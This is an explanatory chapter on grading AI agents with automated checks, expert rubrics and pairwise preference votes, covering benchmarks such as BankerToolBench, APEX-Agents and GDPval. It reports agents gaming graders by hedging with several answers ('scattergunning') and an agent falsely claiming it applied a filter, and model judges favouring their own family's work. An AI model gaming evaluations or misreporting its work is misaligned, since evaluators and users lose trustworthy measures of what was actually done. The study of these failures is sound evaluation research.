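### The case for narrow checks

Yao and colleagues defend their database check as fast and faithful. They write the tasks slowly and carefully so that grading needs no human opinion. A checker also applies the same rule to every submission, which people find hard to do. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged.

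If the checker is right, work must pass it to count as finished. A patch that doesn't fix the bug isn't finished, however elegant the code, and there's no point in paying an expert to review its style. On this view, a pass rate is an upper limit on the share of finished work, and it misleads only people who read it as the share itself. METR takes a similar position and says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. But the model with the higher pass rate doesn't always finish more work. In SABench, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same rate of completed goals but differed widely on unauthorised changes.

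The defence is weaker when developers use a check to train agents, because what the check omits then matters even if everyone reads the score correctly. Abrich identifies three published training methods that base their rewards on AppWorld's tests, including those for the dinner task. An agent that sent a coworker the same request twice would earn the full reward, so the training would neither encourage nor correct the mistake.

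## Grading professional work with rubrics

A person who asks for a financial model or a legal memo can seldom describe the right result as exactly as the writer of a database check can list the records that should exist when the agent finishes. A financial model is a workbook that forecasts a company's finances, often to estimate what the company is worth. Two experienced bankers may compare the company with different rivals, assume different growth rates and reach different values that may both be defensible. A checker that compared an agent's workbook with one banker's file, as OSWorld does with its bookkeeping spreadsheet, would fail the other banker's workbook.

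Professional work can match the expected numbers or conclusion and still have faults. A spreadsheet cell looks the same whether an agent typed in a forecast profit or calculated it with a formula, but only the formula updates when somebody changes the growth rate. A legal memo can reach the right conclusion from a misread clause, or mention the main risk only on the last page. Code can detect some of these faults, but no single rule covers them all. Benchmarks for professional work therefore often use rubrics, which divide the overall judgement into many smaller ones.

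### Writing criteria and adding up the score

An expert usually begins a rubric by doing the task and noting what makes the result acceptable. Each point becomes a criterion that a grader can mark as met or unmet. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) recommends criteria that are clear, test only one requirement and need no outside reference. "The revenue is correct and well presented" tests two things, and the grader would have to look up the correct revenue. "The workbook gives 2025 revenue of $84 million" avoids both problems.

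The expert then gives each criterion a weight. The banking benchmark described below uses 10 for critical criteria, 5 for major ones, 3 for minor ones and 1 for those that are merely nice to have. A person or a model judge marks every criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met as a percentage of the total weight:

score = 100 × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

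Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *p* is 1 if the deliverable meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a manager wants a workbook that forecasts the profits of two companies after a merger, with a one-page memo. A very short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The workbook subtracts the merger's savings from costs | 10 | Met |
| The workbook gives 2025 revenue of $84 million | 5 | Met |
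| Formulas calculate the forecast profits | 5 | Met |
| The memo and the workbook give the same profit for 2027 | 3 | Unmet |
| The workbook's tabs have the names in the request | 1 | Met |

The agent earns 21 of 24 points, or 87.5%. If the grader wrongly marked the first criterion as unmet, the score would fall to 11 ÷ 24, or 45.8%. The same mistake on the tab names would lower the score by only 4.2 percentage points.

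A wrong verdict does much less harm in a long rubric. If the weights add up to 600, even a critical criterion is worth only 1.7 percentage points. But a real error by the agent also lowers the score by only that much. An agent that added the savings to revenue and did everything else right would score 98.3%, although nobody could use its forecast.

A benchmark can prevent this by failing any deliverable that misses a critical criterion, regardless of its total score. But the verdict, like the success rate in OSWorld 2.0, is then very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If there are 20 critical criteria and the grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking each one as missed, a flawless deliverable would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

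### BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks modelled on the work of junior investment bankers, who prepare the figures and documents for mergers, share sales and large loans. Bankers needed five hours on average to complete a task, and up to 21. The agent receives a request like one from a senior colleague, a folder of documents, and tools for looking up market data, company filings and company profiles. It sees only what was available on a fixed past date, so later news can't change the answer. It must deliver the files a banker would, such as a workbook and a slide deck.

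At least four bankers worked on each task. The banker who wrote the task completed it, ran an AI agent on the same request, and compared the two results before finishing the rubric. A second banker reviewed everything, and two more had to accept the task. The rubrics have 150 criteria on average, covering technical correctness, presentation, instruction following, sources and assumptions, consistency between files, and disclosure of risks.

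Gandalf, a grading agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, marked the criteria. It opened the files and could run code, so it could tell a formula from a typed number. It agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, and two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%.

The main result is a partial score. GPT-5.4 did best of nine models and still missed nearly half of the criteria. Because a partial score is hard to interpret alone, Lau and colleagues also asked bankers to rate deliverables from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send to a manager as is). No deliverable got a 5. They then found the partial score that best separated work rated 4 or 5, which needed light edits at most, from the rest. GPT-5.4 reached that threshold in 16% of tasks, and did so in all three runs in 13%. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

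Only 2% of GPT-5.4's deliverables met every critical criterion, so most of those above the threshold missed at least one. The threshold may be too lenient, or the grader may have wrongly marked some critical criteria as unmet, as in the calculation above. Meeting all of them doesn't guarantee that a deliverable is fit for a client either. Lau and colleagues warn that even one with a score over 95 can be unfit.

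The detailed verdicts are more useful than the total score for finding out what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on presentation, and its workbooks looked promising, but it had typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them, which bankers consider unacceptable. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue, the same mistake as in the example above.

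Some failures came from conventions that the request didn't mention. Scores rose significantly when bankers added to the request the background knowledge and formatting rules that an experienced colleague would take for granted. An agent's score may therefore understate how useful it is to a banker who writes unusually detailed requests.

LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a score of 76.1% for MiniMax M3, which seems to be the only newer result on public leaderboards. The benchmark has changed since April, so scores from different versions should not be compared, even though 76.1% would be a large improvement. In 24 runs on version 1.1, two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, met 66.3% of the criteria, a larger share than GPT-5.4 met on the first version. The new rubrics are also shorter, with about 103 criteria per task in those runs.

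### APEX-Agents

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Their benchmark, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each task has only about four criteria. Every criterion is essential, so they need no weights, and an agent passes a task only if it meets them all. The main score is therefore a success rate.

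To create realistic files, teams of professionals acted out projects for five to ten days, with one person playing the customer. They produced emails, spreadsheets and reports, on average 166 files per project. Tasks draw on these files. One is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation workbook and the earnings in the annual accounts. A single criterion that checks the final ratio covers many steps, because a mistake in any of them will usually change it. Experts estimated that a task takes a professional 1.8 hours on average.

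A model judge reads the request, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the trajectory. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria, a far higher rate than Gandalf's. The work was probably easier to judge, since 422 of the 480 tasks ask for a written reply rather than a file. The judge wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that outputs met, so a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass about 93% of the time (0.981⁴).

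Lau and colleagues object that such short rubrics can reward unusable work, and an agent can indeed give the correct ratio but leave the workbook in a mess. A pass on APEX-Agents is easier to interpret, though, because it means the agent got every essential point right. Both companies recruit experts through their own talent marketplaces, and each has an interest in promoting its own benchmark.

APEX-Agents also reports a partial score. In a merger task described in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, an agent that gets five of the eight required values right fails the task but still earns partial credit. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with a success rate of 24.0% and a partial score of 39.5%.

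### Several answers to one question

By July 2026, models had begun to raise their scores on APEX-Agents by hedging. If a company's value depended on whether the agent used the mean or the median of some figures, the agent gave both results. The judge checked only whether the right answer was present, so the extra one didn't lower the score. This is the clearest evidence for the common objection that rubrics reward only what their author listed. WebArena's `must_include` has the same weakness.

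Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour scattergunning in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They reduced the benchmark to 240 tasks and had experts confirm that each has one right answer, which the agent can find in the project's emails or documents. They also told agents not to hedge and tuned a new judge to give hedged answers no credit. Despite the warning, the success rates of some older models fell by more than 20%, while those of most of the newest models did not fall.

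Hedging is sometimes appropriate, such as when a careful professional would point out that a request is unclear. The new judge also has to distinguish a hedge from a harmless remark in brackets. It wrongly rejected 8.0% of correct items in a test set, compared with 5.3% for a simple judge. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a perfect agent would pass only about 72% of tasks with four criteria each. The best agents now pass more than 72%, so the judge's errors must be rarer on the leaderboard or concentrated in a few tasks.

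In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest success rate at 84.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order is uncertain. Part of the rise in scores since January comes from a revision that made the tasks clearer, but scores had already climbed steeply before then. Mercor's *Model releases* gives 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the original tasks.

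Agents do much worse on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks graded on finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best score is 27.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. A high score on APEX-Agents, where most tasks need only a written reply, is therefore weak evidence that an agent can draft a complete legal document.

### How bankers tested the graders

Both benchmarks depend on a model that marks criteria correctly. In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues published a direct test of this called BankerVerifierBench. They randomly chose 24 BankerToolBench tasks, took one agent's run on each, and had two bankers independently mark all 2,464 criteria with the original files open. A senior reviewer settled disagreements and corrected mistakes.

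The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria. With 66.3% of criteria met in the final labels, they would have agreed on about 55.3% by chance, so Cohen's kappa (κ) is (92.1 − 55.3) ÷ (100 − 55.3), or 0.82.

A κ of 0.82 indicates that the bankers mostly understood the criteria the same way. It doesn't measure whether the criteria were the right ones, since two people can agree that a workbook's tabs are misnamed and both think the names don't matter.

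The study compared four graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash. They differ mainly in the evidence they can inspect:

| Grader | Evidence | Wrong verdicts | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files, with a terminal and the same tools as the agent | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from files that the agent changed | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The trajectory, without the files | 11.1% | $80.92 |
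| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, opened through a planned routine | 18.5% | $53.25 |

For three of the graders, marking all 24 runs once cost between three and six times the $14.36 spent on the agents' work. Archipelago and AutoRubric judge each criterion in a separate request and have to send their evidence every time. Gandalf marks about half of a rubric in one session, so it can reuse what it has already read.

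AutoRubric did surprisingly well for a grader that never opens a file. The trajectory records most of what the agent wrote into its workbook, which is enough to confirm a number or the presence of a section. AutoRubric was much less reliable on appearance and accounting rules, because checking those requires the finished file.

All four graders had trouble tracing a value from one file or tab to another, with error rates from 14.1% to 28.8%. The invented rubric above has a criterion of this kind, which requires the profit in the memo to match the profit in the workbook. Error rates were similar for criteria on visual style, at 16.1% to 25.0%, and much lower for checking a stated number, at 4.8% to 11.8%.

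### Counting missed faults

Because most criteria were met, a grader that accepted every one would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision and recall, and calculate both for the unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On an average pass, Gandalf found 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 111 that were met. Its precision was 86.6% and its recall 86.2%, giving an F1 of 0.864. A grader that accepts everything scores 0. Archipelago scored 0.852, too close to Gandalf's score to establish a real difference, and Agent-as-a-Judge scored 0.702. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's advantage over Archipelago was therefore its lower price, but with GPT-5.4 it was also clearly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.892 against 0.765.

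F1 treats both kinds of mistake alike, although missing a fault raises a deliverable's score and rejecting a met criterion lowers it. When Gandalf used GPT-6.1 Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.849. But the number of faults it missed fell from about 115 to 22, and the number of met criteria it rejected rose from 111 to about 266. These counts imply that it would mark 66% of the criteria as met with Gemini and 56% with GPT-6.1 Sol, so changing the judge's model would lower the same deliverables' scores by about ten points before weighting. Readers therefore need to know which model did the grading to interpret a published rubric score.

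### What the winning design owes to its parts

Dücker and colleagues designed the grader Gandalf to choose what to open for each criterion and to work in the agent's environment, with written guidance on the conventions of the field. In a separate experiment, they switched the guidance and the extra data tools on and off. Neither had a clear effect, and F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881.

The guidance made Gandalf mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, so it caught more faults but also raised more false alarms. The tools may have added little because the agent had usually saved the market data it looked up, and many criteria already contained the expected value. The guidance and tools might both matter more for rubrics that leave such details out. Gandalf could choose what to inspect and had access to the files throughout the experiment, so the results can't show how much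 either contributes.

Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, built both the test set and the winning grader, Gandalf, so it may have unintentionally favoured its own design. RewardKit, a similar grader that another team developed at about the same time, was about as accurate as Gandalf with three of four models and only 0.012 behind with the fourth, and it cost 24% to 44% less. This eases the concern somewhat, because it suggests that the general approach works and that Gandalf has no special advantage.

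On a second, private set of 396 criteria about personal errands, such as sending messages and booking appointments, Gandalf again had the highest F1 of the original four graders, at 0.955. AutoRubric scored 0.934 at less than a fifth of the cost. Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%, probably because text from files is poor evidence of whether an agent sent a message. Outside teams cannot repeat this test without the data, and both sets contain only 24 tasks.

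### Research reports and coding runs

Banking rubrics mostly concern finished files. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges of two other kinds of work. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, released in June, has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding runs. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the coding runs average 49,400. Two groups of people marked every criterion and agreed on 90.4% of them (κ = 0.81).

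The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects. A judge that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding runs, at 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when compared with the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as a trained person. Gandalf scored roughly 90% on the bankers' criteria by the same kind of calculation.

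An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on coding runs but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use. These criteria are hard to grade because the judge may have to inspect every tool call in a long trajectory. Judges can also mistake a related success for the one the criterion requires. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a secret key, and the assistant correctly refuses but mentions the hidden instruction behind the refusal. The judge marks the criterion against revealing hidden instructions as met because the assistant protected the key.

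Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Verdicts on a benchmark that keeps such criteria will probably be less reliable than theirs.

They also found that a majority vote of several verdicts improved accuracy, though each extra vote helped less, and that judging several criteria together saved money but reduced accuracy somewhat. In the banking study, Gandalf's F1 rose from 0.858 with 64 criteria per session to 0.880 with 16. Reducing the number to 4 nearly tripled the cost without improving F1 further.

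### Whose standards, and what they leave out

Reliable verdicts are of limited use if the criteria reflect one expert's taste. In early work on BankerToolBench, committees of bankers who graded the same deliverables without a rubric pointed out very different flaws. They struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. One criterion in the published paper requires a slide deck to use the bank's standard blue. An agent that used Netflix red lost credit for that criterion, though another bank might have preferred the red.

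Lau and colleagues responded by giving the bankers draft criteria from a language model, templates for common kinds of task, and targets for the weight of each category. Reviewers could then remove criteria that were too personal. This makes rubrics more consistent, but the targets came from the initial judgement of senior bankers, so the method partly replaces one person's taste with the profession's. That is arguably the right standard for a benchmark of banking work. A firm with different priorities can keep the verdict on each criterion and change the weights.

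APEX-Agents used a different safeguard, in which professionals completed 96 tasks from scratch that others had worked on. This could reveal a rubric that accepted only its author's approach. The professionals found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the supporting data in 10% of the tasks.

A rubric can also omit something important because nobody thought of it. The bankers kept finding new flaws in deliverables, so their rubrics grew past 100 criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues, also at Handshake AI, automate the search for missing criteria. One model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric. Another, which is given only the task and the response, lists what a good answer would still need, and these points become new criteria. The method also generates deliberately bad responses to look for faults that the rubric does not cover.

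On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, the finished rubrics' rankings of responses matched those from the expert rubrics more closely than any rival automatic method's did. Across all five benchmarks tested, the finished rubrics beat the best rival by 9%. But agreement with expert rubrics can't show what the experts forgot. Longer rubrics also take more work to write and grade, and they give each serious error less weight in the score, so Tkachenko and colleagues recommend the fewest criteria that separate good work from bad and still catch the faults that matter.

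Some rubrics subtract points for faults, which could include hedging, but the rubric's writer still has to foresee each one. Unforeseen faults are a greater risk in training, where an agent has many chances to discover what the rubric misses. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of their tasks with the rubric score as the only reward. On the other 20 tasks, scores rose from 1% and 3% to between 11% and 14%, and the researchers saw no sign that the models were gaming the rubric. This is weak reassurance, because models that start with such low scores can improve a great deal by doing more of the work.

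A more direct test of a rubric is whether experts prefer the deliverable with the higher score. If the criteria were eccentric or had missed something important, bankers would often choose the lower-scoring one. Lau and colleagues report that their scores align with bankers' preferences and with separate ratings of how close each deliverable was to being ready.

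## Grading by preference between two results

BankerToolBench checked its rubric scores against bankers' choices between deliverables. Preference grading uses such choices as the grade itself. Suppose two agents each receive the request for a merger forecast with a one-page memo. A judge opens both sets of files, labelled only A and B, and picks the better set or declares a tie.

The method also suits agents that operate a computer. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena where a user submits a task and two agents attempt it at the same time, on identical virtual machines with the same files and limits on steps and time. A judge watches both replays, inspects both results and votes before the server reveals the agents' names. The judge can choose a side, call a tie, declare both results unacceptable or abstain. A random share of comparisons goes to three judges, to measure how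 often they agree. Kovuru and Jannu work for the company that makes CoArena. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, so they are not evidence about any agent.

### From votes to a rating and back

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 requests. The judges prefer A's work 60 times and B's 25 times, and call 15 ties. A's win rate is 60%, and its win-or-tie rate is 75%. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A's score is 67.5%. Published results use all three conventions, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

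These percentages describe one pair of agents. A leaderboard with 40 agents has 780 pairs, and many of them may never meet. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, fills the gaps by giving each agent a single strength, here *a* for agent A and *b* for agent B:

P(A beats B) = e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Only the difference between the strengths matters. Software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

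P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The same formula turned round gives the rating gap for a score *p*:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A's score of 67.5% therefore puts it 400 × log₁₀(0.675 ÷ 0.325) = 127 points above B. Putting 127 back into the Elo formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−127 ÷ 400)) = 67.5% again. Other gaps work the same way:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated agent |
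|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Suppose B also scores 60% against a third agent, C, a gap of 70 points. The model then puts A 197 points above C and predicts that A would score about 76% against C, even though A and C have never met. This prediction can be wrong if C is strong exactly where A is weak, and C might even beat A. No set of single ratings can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

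A hundred votes also leave the gap uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for A's 67.5% runs from about 59% to 76%, which corresponds to a gap of 64 to 199 points.

Some arenas adjust the ratings after every vote. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, uses this rule:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is 4. If B beat A despite the gap of 127 points, B would gain 4 × (1 − 0.325) = 2.7 points. Ratings from this rule depend on the order in which the votes arrive, so Kovuru and Jannu use it only to show voters an immediate effect, and publish ratings refit from all the votes. Refitting requires chains of wins and losses that connect every agent to every other. An agent that has lost every comparison, for example, has no finite rating.

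### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known preference benchmark for professional work, compares AI with people. It covers 44 occupations, ranging from law and nursing to real estate and journalism. These are the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 220 of which OpenAI has made public.

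Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

Other experts in the same occupation grade a model by reading the request and reference files, ranking the unlabelled deliverables and explaining their choice. For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours.

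The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised a model could have favoured or penalised it.

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, so the experts still preferred the human's work slightly more than half the time. Claude did better on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The model that does best on a preference benchmark may therefore not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

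The figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, are much higher. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Because these figures include ties, a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without ever beating a professional. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

GDPval also covers only work that the request describes fully. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would do in jobs where much of the work is finding out what the manager wants.

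### How often the judges agree

GDPval scores each verdict as 1 if the judge prefers the model's work, 0 if the judge prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between two human experts averaged 70.8%.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would agree with the experts at least 50% of the time, because a tie always gets at least half credit. Above that baseline, the automated grader achieves only about three quarters of the agreement that experts have with each other (15.7 points against 20.8).

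Agreement between experts can be low without any of them being wrong. One lawyer may care most about a missing clause, and another about a memo that runs too long. A win rate averaged over many experts is a useful estimate of how often a member of the profession would prefer the model's work, even if no single verdict is reliable. But the benchmark needs more votes as the model's work and the professional's get closer in quality. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

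The automated grader agreed least with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed the internet or a programming language it couldn't run. OpenAI still recommends human experts and treats the grader as a cheaper substitute.

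### The same tasks with model judges

Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard called GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks. It shares its requests with GDPval but measures something different, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* makes clear:

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's opponent | A professional's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | One of three AI models |
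| Treatment of ties | Reported with wins or left out | Half a win for each side |
| Score | Percentage | Elo rating |
| Fixed point | The professional's work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600 |

The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents supplied as text and as images. For each comparison, the software draws one judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Early comparisons spread each model across many tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, since a near-certain win adds little information. The ratings come from a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for judging quality.

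GDPval-AA doesn't compare models' work with human deliverables, so its ratings can't show whether a model matches a professional. A model could gain 200 points while remaining below the professional standard in every occupation, or while already being far above it. The advantages of GDPval-AA are its lower cost and a scale with no ceiling. GDPval's percentages stop separating models once most of them beat the human nearly every time, but GDPval-AA can still compare those models with each other.

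The two benchmarks also run agents in different software. Artificial Analysis runs every model in its own program, with web search, a code tool and up to 250 turns. OpenAI sampled Claude through Claude's ordinary user interface and gave its own models web search and a code tool. The same model could therefore produce different work on the two benchmarks.

### An arena for computer-use agents

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise voting to agents that operate a desktop. A user chose Windows or Ubuntu, prepared the machine by opening websites or uploading files, and typed a request. Two anonymous agents attempted it in parallel on identical virtual machines. The user then compared the recordings, voted for one agent or a tie, and marked each attempt as correct or incorrect.

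After removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and very weak agents, the researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users, most of them paid participants. They also had three people label each of 100 recordings independently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness. Here are the top five agents, with GPT-5 and the lowest-rated agent for comparison:

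| Agent | Elo rating | Judged correct by users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first, 27 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would score about 54% against it. It would score about 87% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it leads by 338 points.

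Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks, but the difference is moderate for the five agents they could also place on OSWorld. The same agents came first and last on both lists, and the other three changed places, for a rank correlation of 0.7. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, is a better example of a reversal. It completed 60.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a record at the time, but came fifth in the arena. It often used a coding tool where clicking would have worked better, and its tool errors didn't appear in the recording, so users saw only a poor result. Its arena rating is uncertain because it is based on 110 votes.

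Such differences could arise because users value things that a checker ignores, or because their requests differ from OSWorld's tasks. The published figures better support the second explanation. When the researchers split 1,000 requests by their similarity to OSWorld's tasks, the order of the agents changed between the two halves. Ranking all 12 agents by the share of attempts that users marked correct also gives almost the same order as ranking them by votes, with a correlation of about 0.96, so the votes mostly followed correctness, which differed between these requests and OSWorld. However, the same users gave both labels, and someone who liked an agent's work may have been more likely to call it correct.

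This study's ranking covers only agents from 2024 and 2025, and the best agents of 2026 score far higher on OSWorld-Verified.

Arena built its earlier leaderboards on pairwise votes, but it ranks agents by a method it calls causal tracing, which treats an agent as a system of several components. It applies this method to millions of interactions in which people use agents for their own work. Users do not have to inspect two long runs of the same job, but the ranking depends on a statistical analysis that is harder to follow than a vote.

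### Order, appearance and length

A judge's choice can depend on things that have little to do with the quality of the work, the simplest being the order of the two results. Doroshenko's newsletter lists a test of position bias in 27 models, scored by how often a verdict flips when the two answers change places. The best model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, flipped 19.8% of the time. Some flips may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model can also give different verdicts when shown the same order twice.

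Random order stops position bias from favoring one side, but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a judge decides 80% of comparisons on their merits and picks whichever result comes first in the other 20%. If agent A deserves to win 70% of the time and always comes first, it will win 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%. With random order it will win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, which removes the unfair advantage but understates A's lead. A tester can instead run every comparison in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a tie. This takes twice as many judgments but shows which verdicts depend on order. Artificial Analysis assigns the labels A and B at random, and *Remote Labor Index* (2025) randomizes the order of deliverables for its human evaluators.

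A judge's bias towards work from its own family of models is harder to cancel, because it remains when the two results swap places. Artificial Analysis draws its judges from three companies, so that no family judges every comparison involving its own models. This reduces the bias, but a model from a fourth company still has no judge from its own family to favour it.

Formatting affects human graders' preferences. GPT-5's early GDPval deliverables had obvious visual faults, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt instructing the model to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any faults. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Part of that gain is deserved, because text running off the edge makes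 a slide worse. The prompt also included instructions to check correctness, so the 5 points cannot be attributed to appearance alone.

A better correction is to ask judges about appearance separately. Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, where judges cast separate votes on analysis and presentation, and a rubric covers the checkable requirements. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model but a rubric score of only 42%, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's analysis rating was 1764 to Sol's 1592, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73% for Fable 5. A single vote on which submission was better would have mixed these results in unknown proportions.

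Length is a similar problem, because a longer report may contain more useful material or merely look more thorough. Statisticians can add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model as another term:

log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *c* × (length of A − length of B)

The votes determine both *c* and the strengths, and the corrected ratings estimate how the agents would compare at equal length. The same method works for headings, bullet points or other features that software can count. But it can overcorrect. If one agent writes longer memos because it covers risks that the other misses, the correction takes away credit it earned for covering them.

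A confident tone can mislead a judge, and software can't easily measure it. The judges in AgentRewardBench accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a filter, and a memo that confidently states a wrong figure may persuade a hurried reader in the same way. A judge who has the source documents can look up the figure, which is one reason to supply reference files with both deliverables, as GDPval and GDPval-AA do. Checking takes time, though, and the evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* had a soft limit of 30 minutes to compare two models' work.

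### What a vote picks up

A judge can react to a quality that no rubric writer thought of. GDPval's experts considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. Their written reasons showed that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they failed to follow instructions, and GPT-5 mostly because of poor formatting. Developers can then use such reasons to write criteria.

Votes are also useful when a request has no single right result. The requests in Computer Agent Arena averaged about 17 words, and many left out details the agent needed. Agents that stopped once or twice to ask the user a question won more often than those that asked nothing or asked many times. The questions may not have caused the wins, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, which used questions well, were also strong agents in other respects. A check of only the final state gives no credit for a good question.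 In a close study of 100 cases, Wang and colleagues found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself.

That last finding is a strength or a weakness depending on what the reader wants to know. Sensible partial progress is worth valuing for someone who plans to work alongside an agent, but not for someone who wants a finished expense claim.

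### What a vote leaves open

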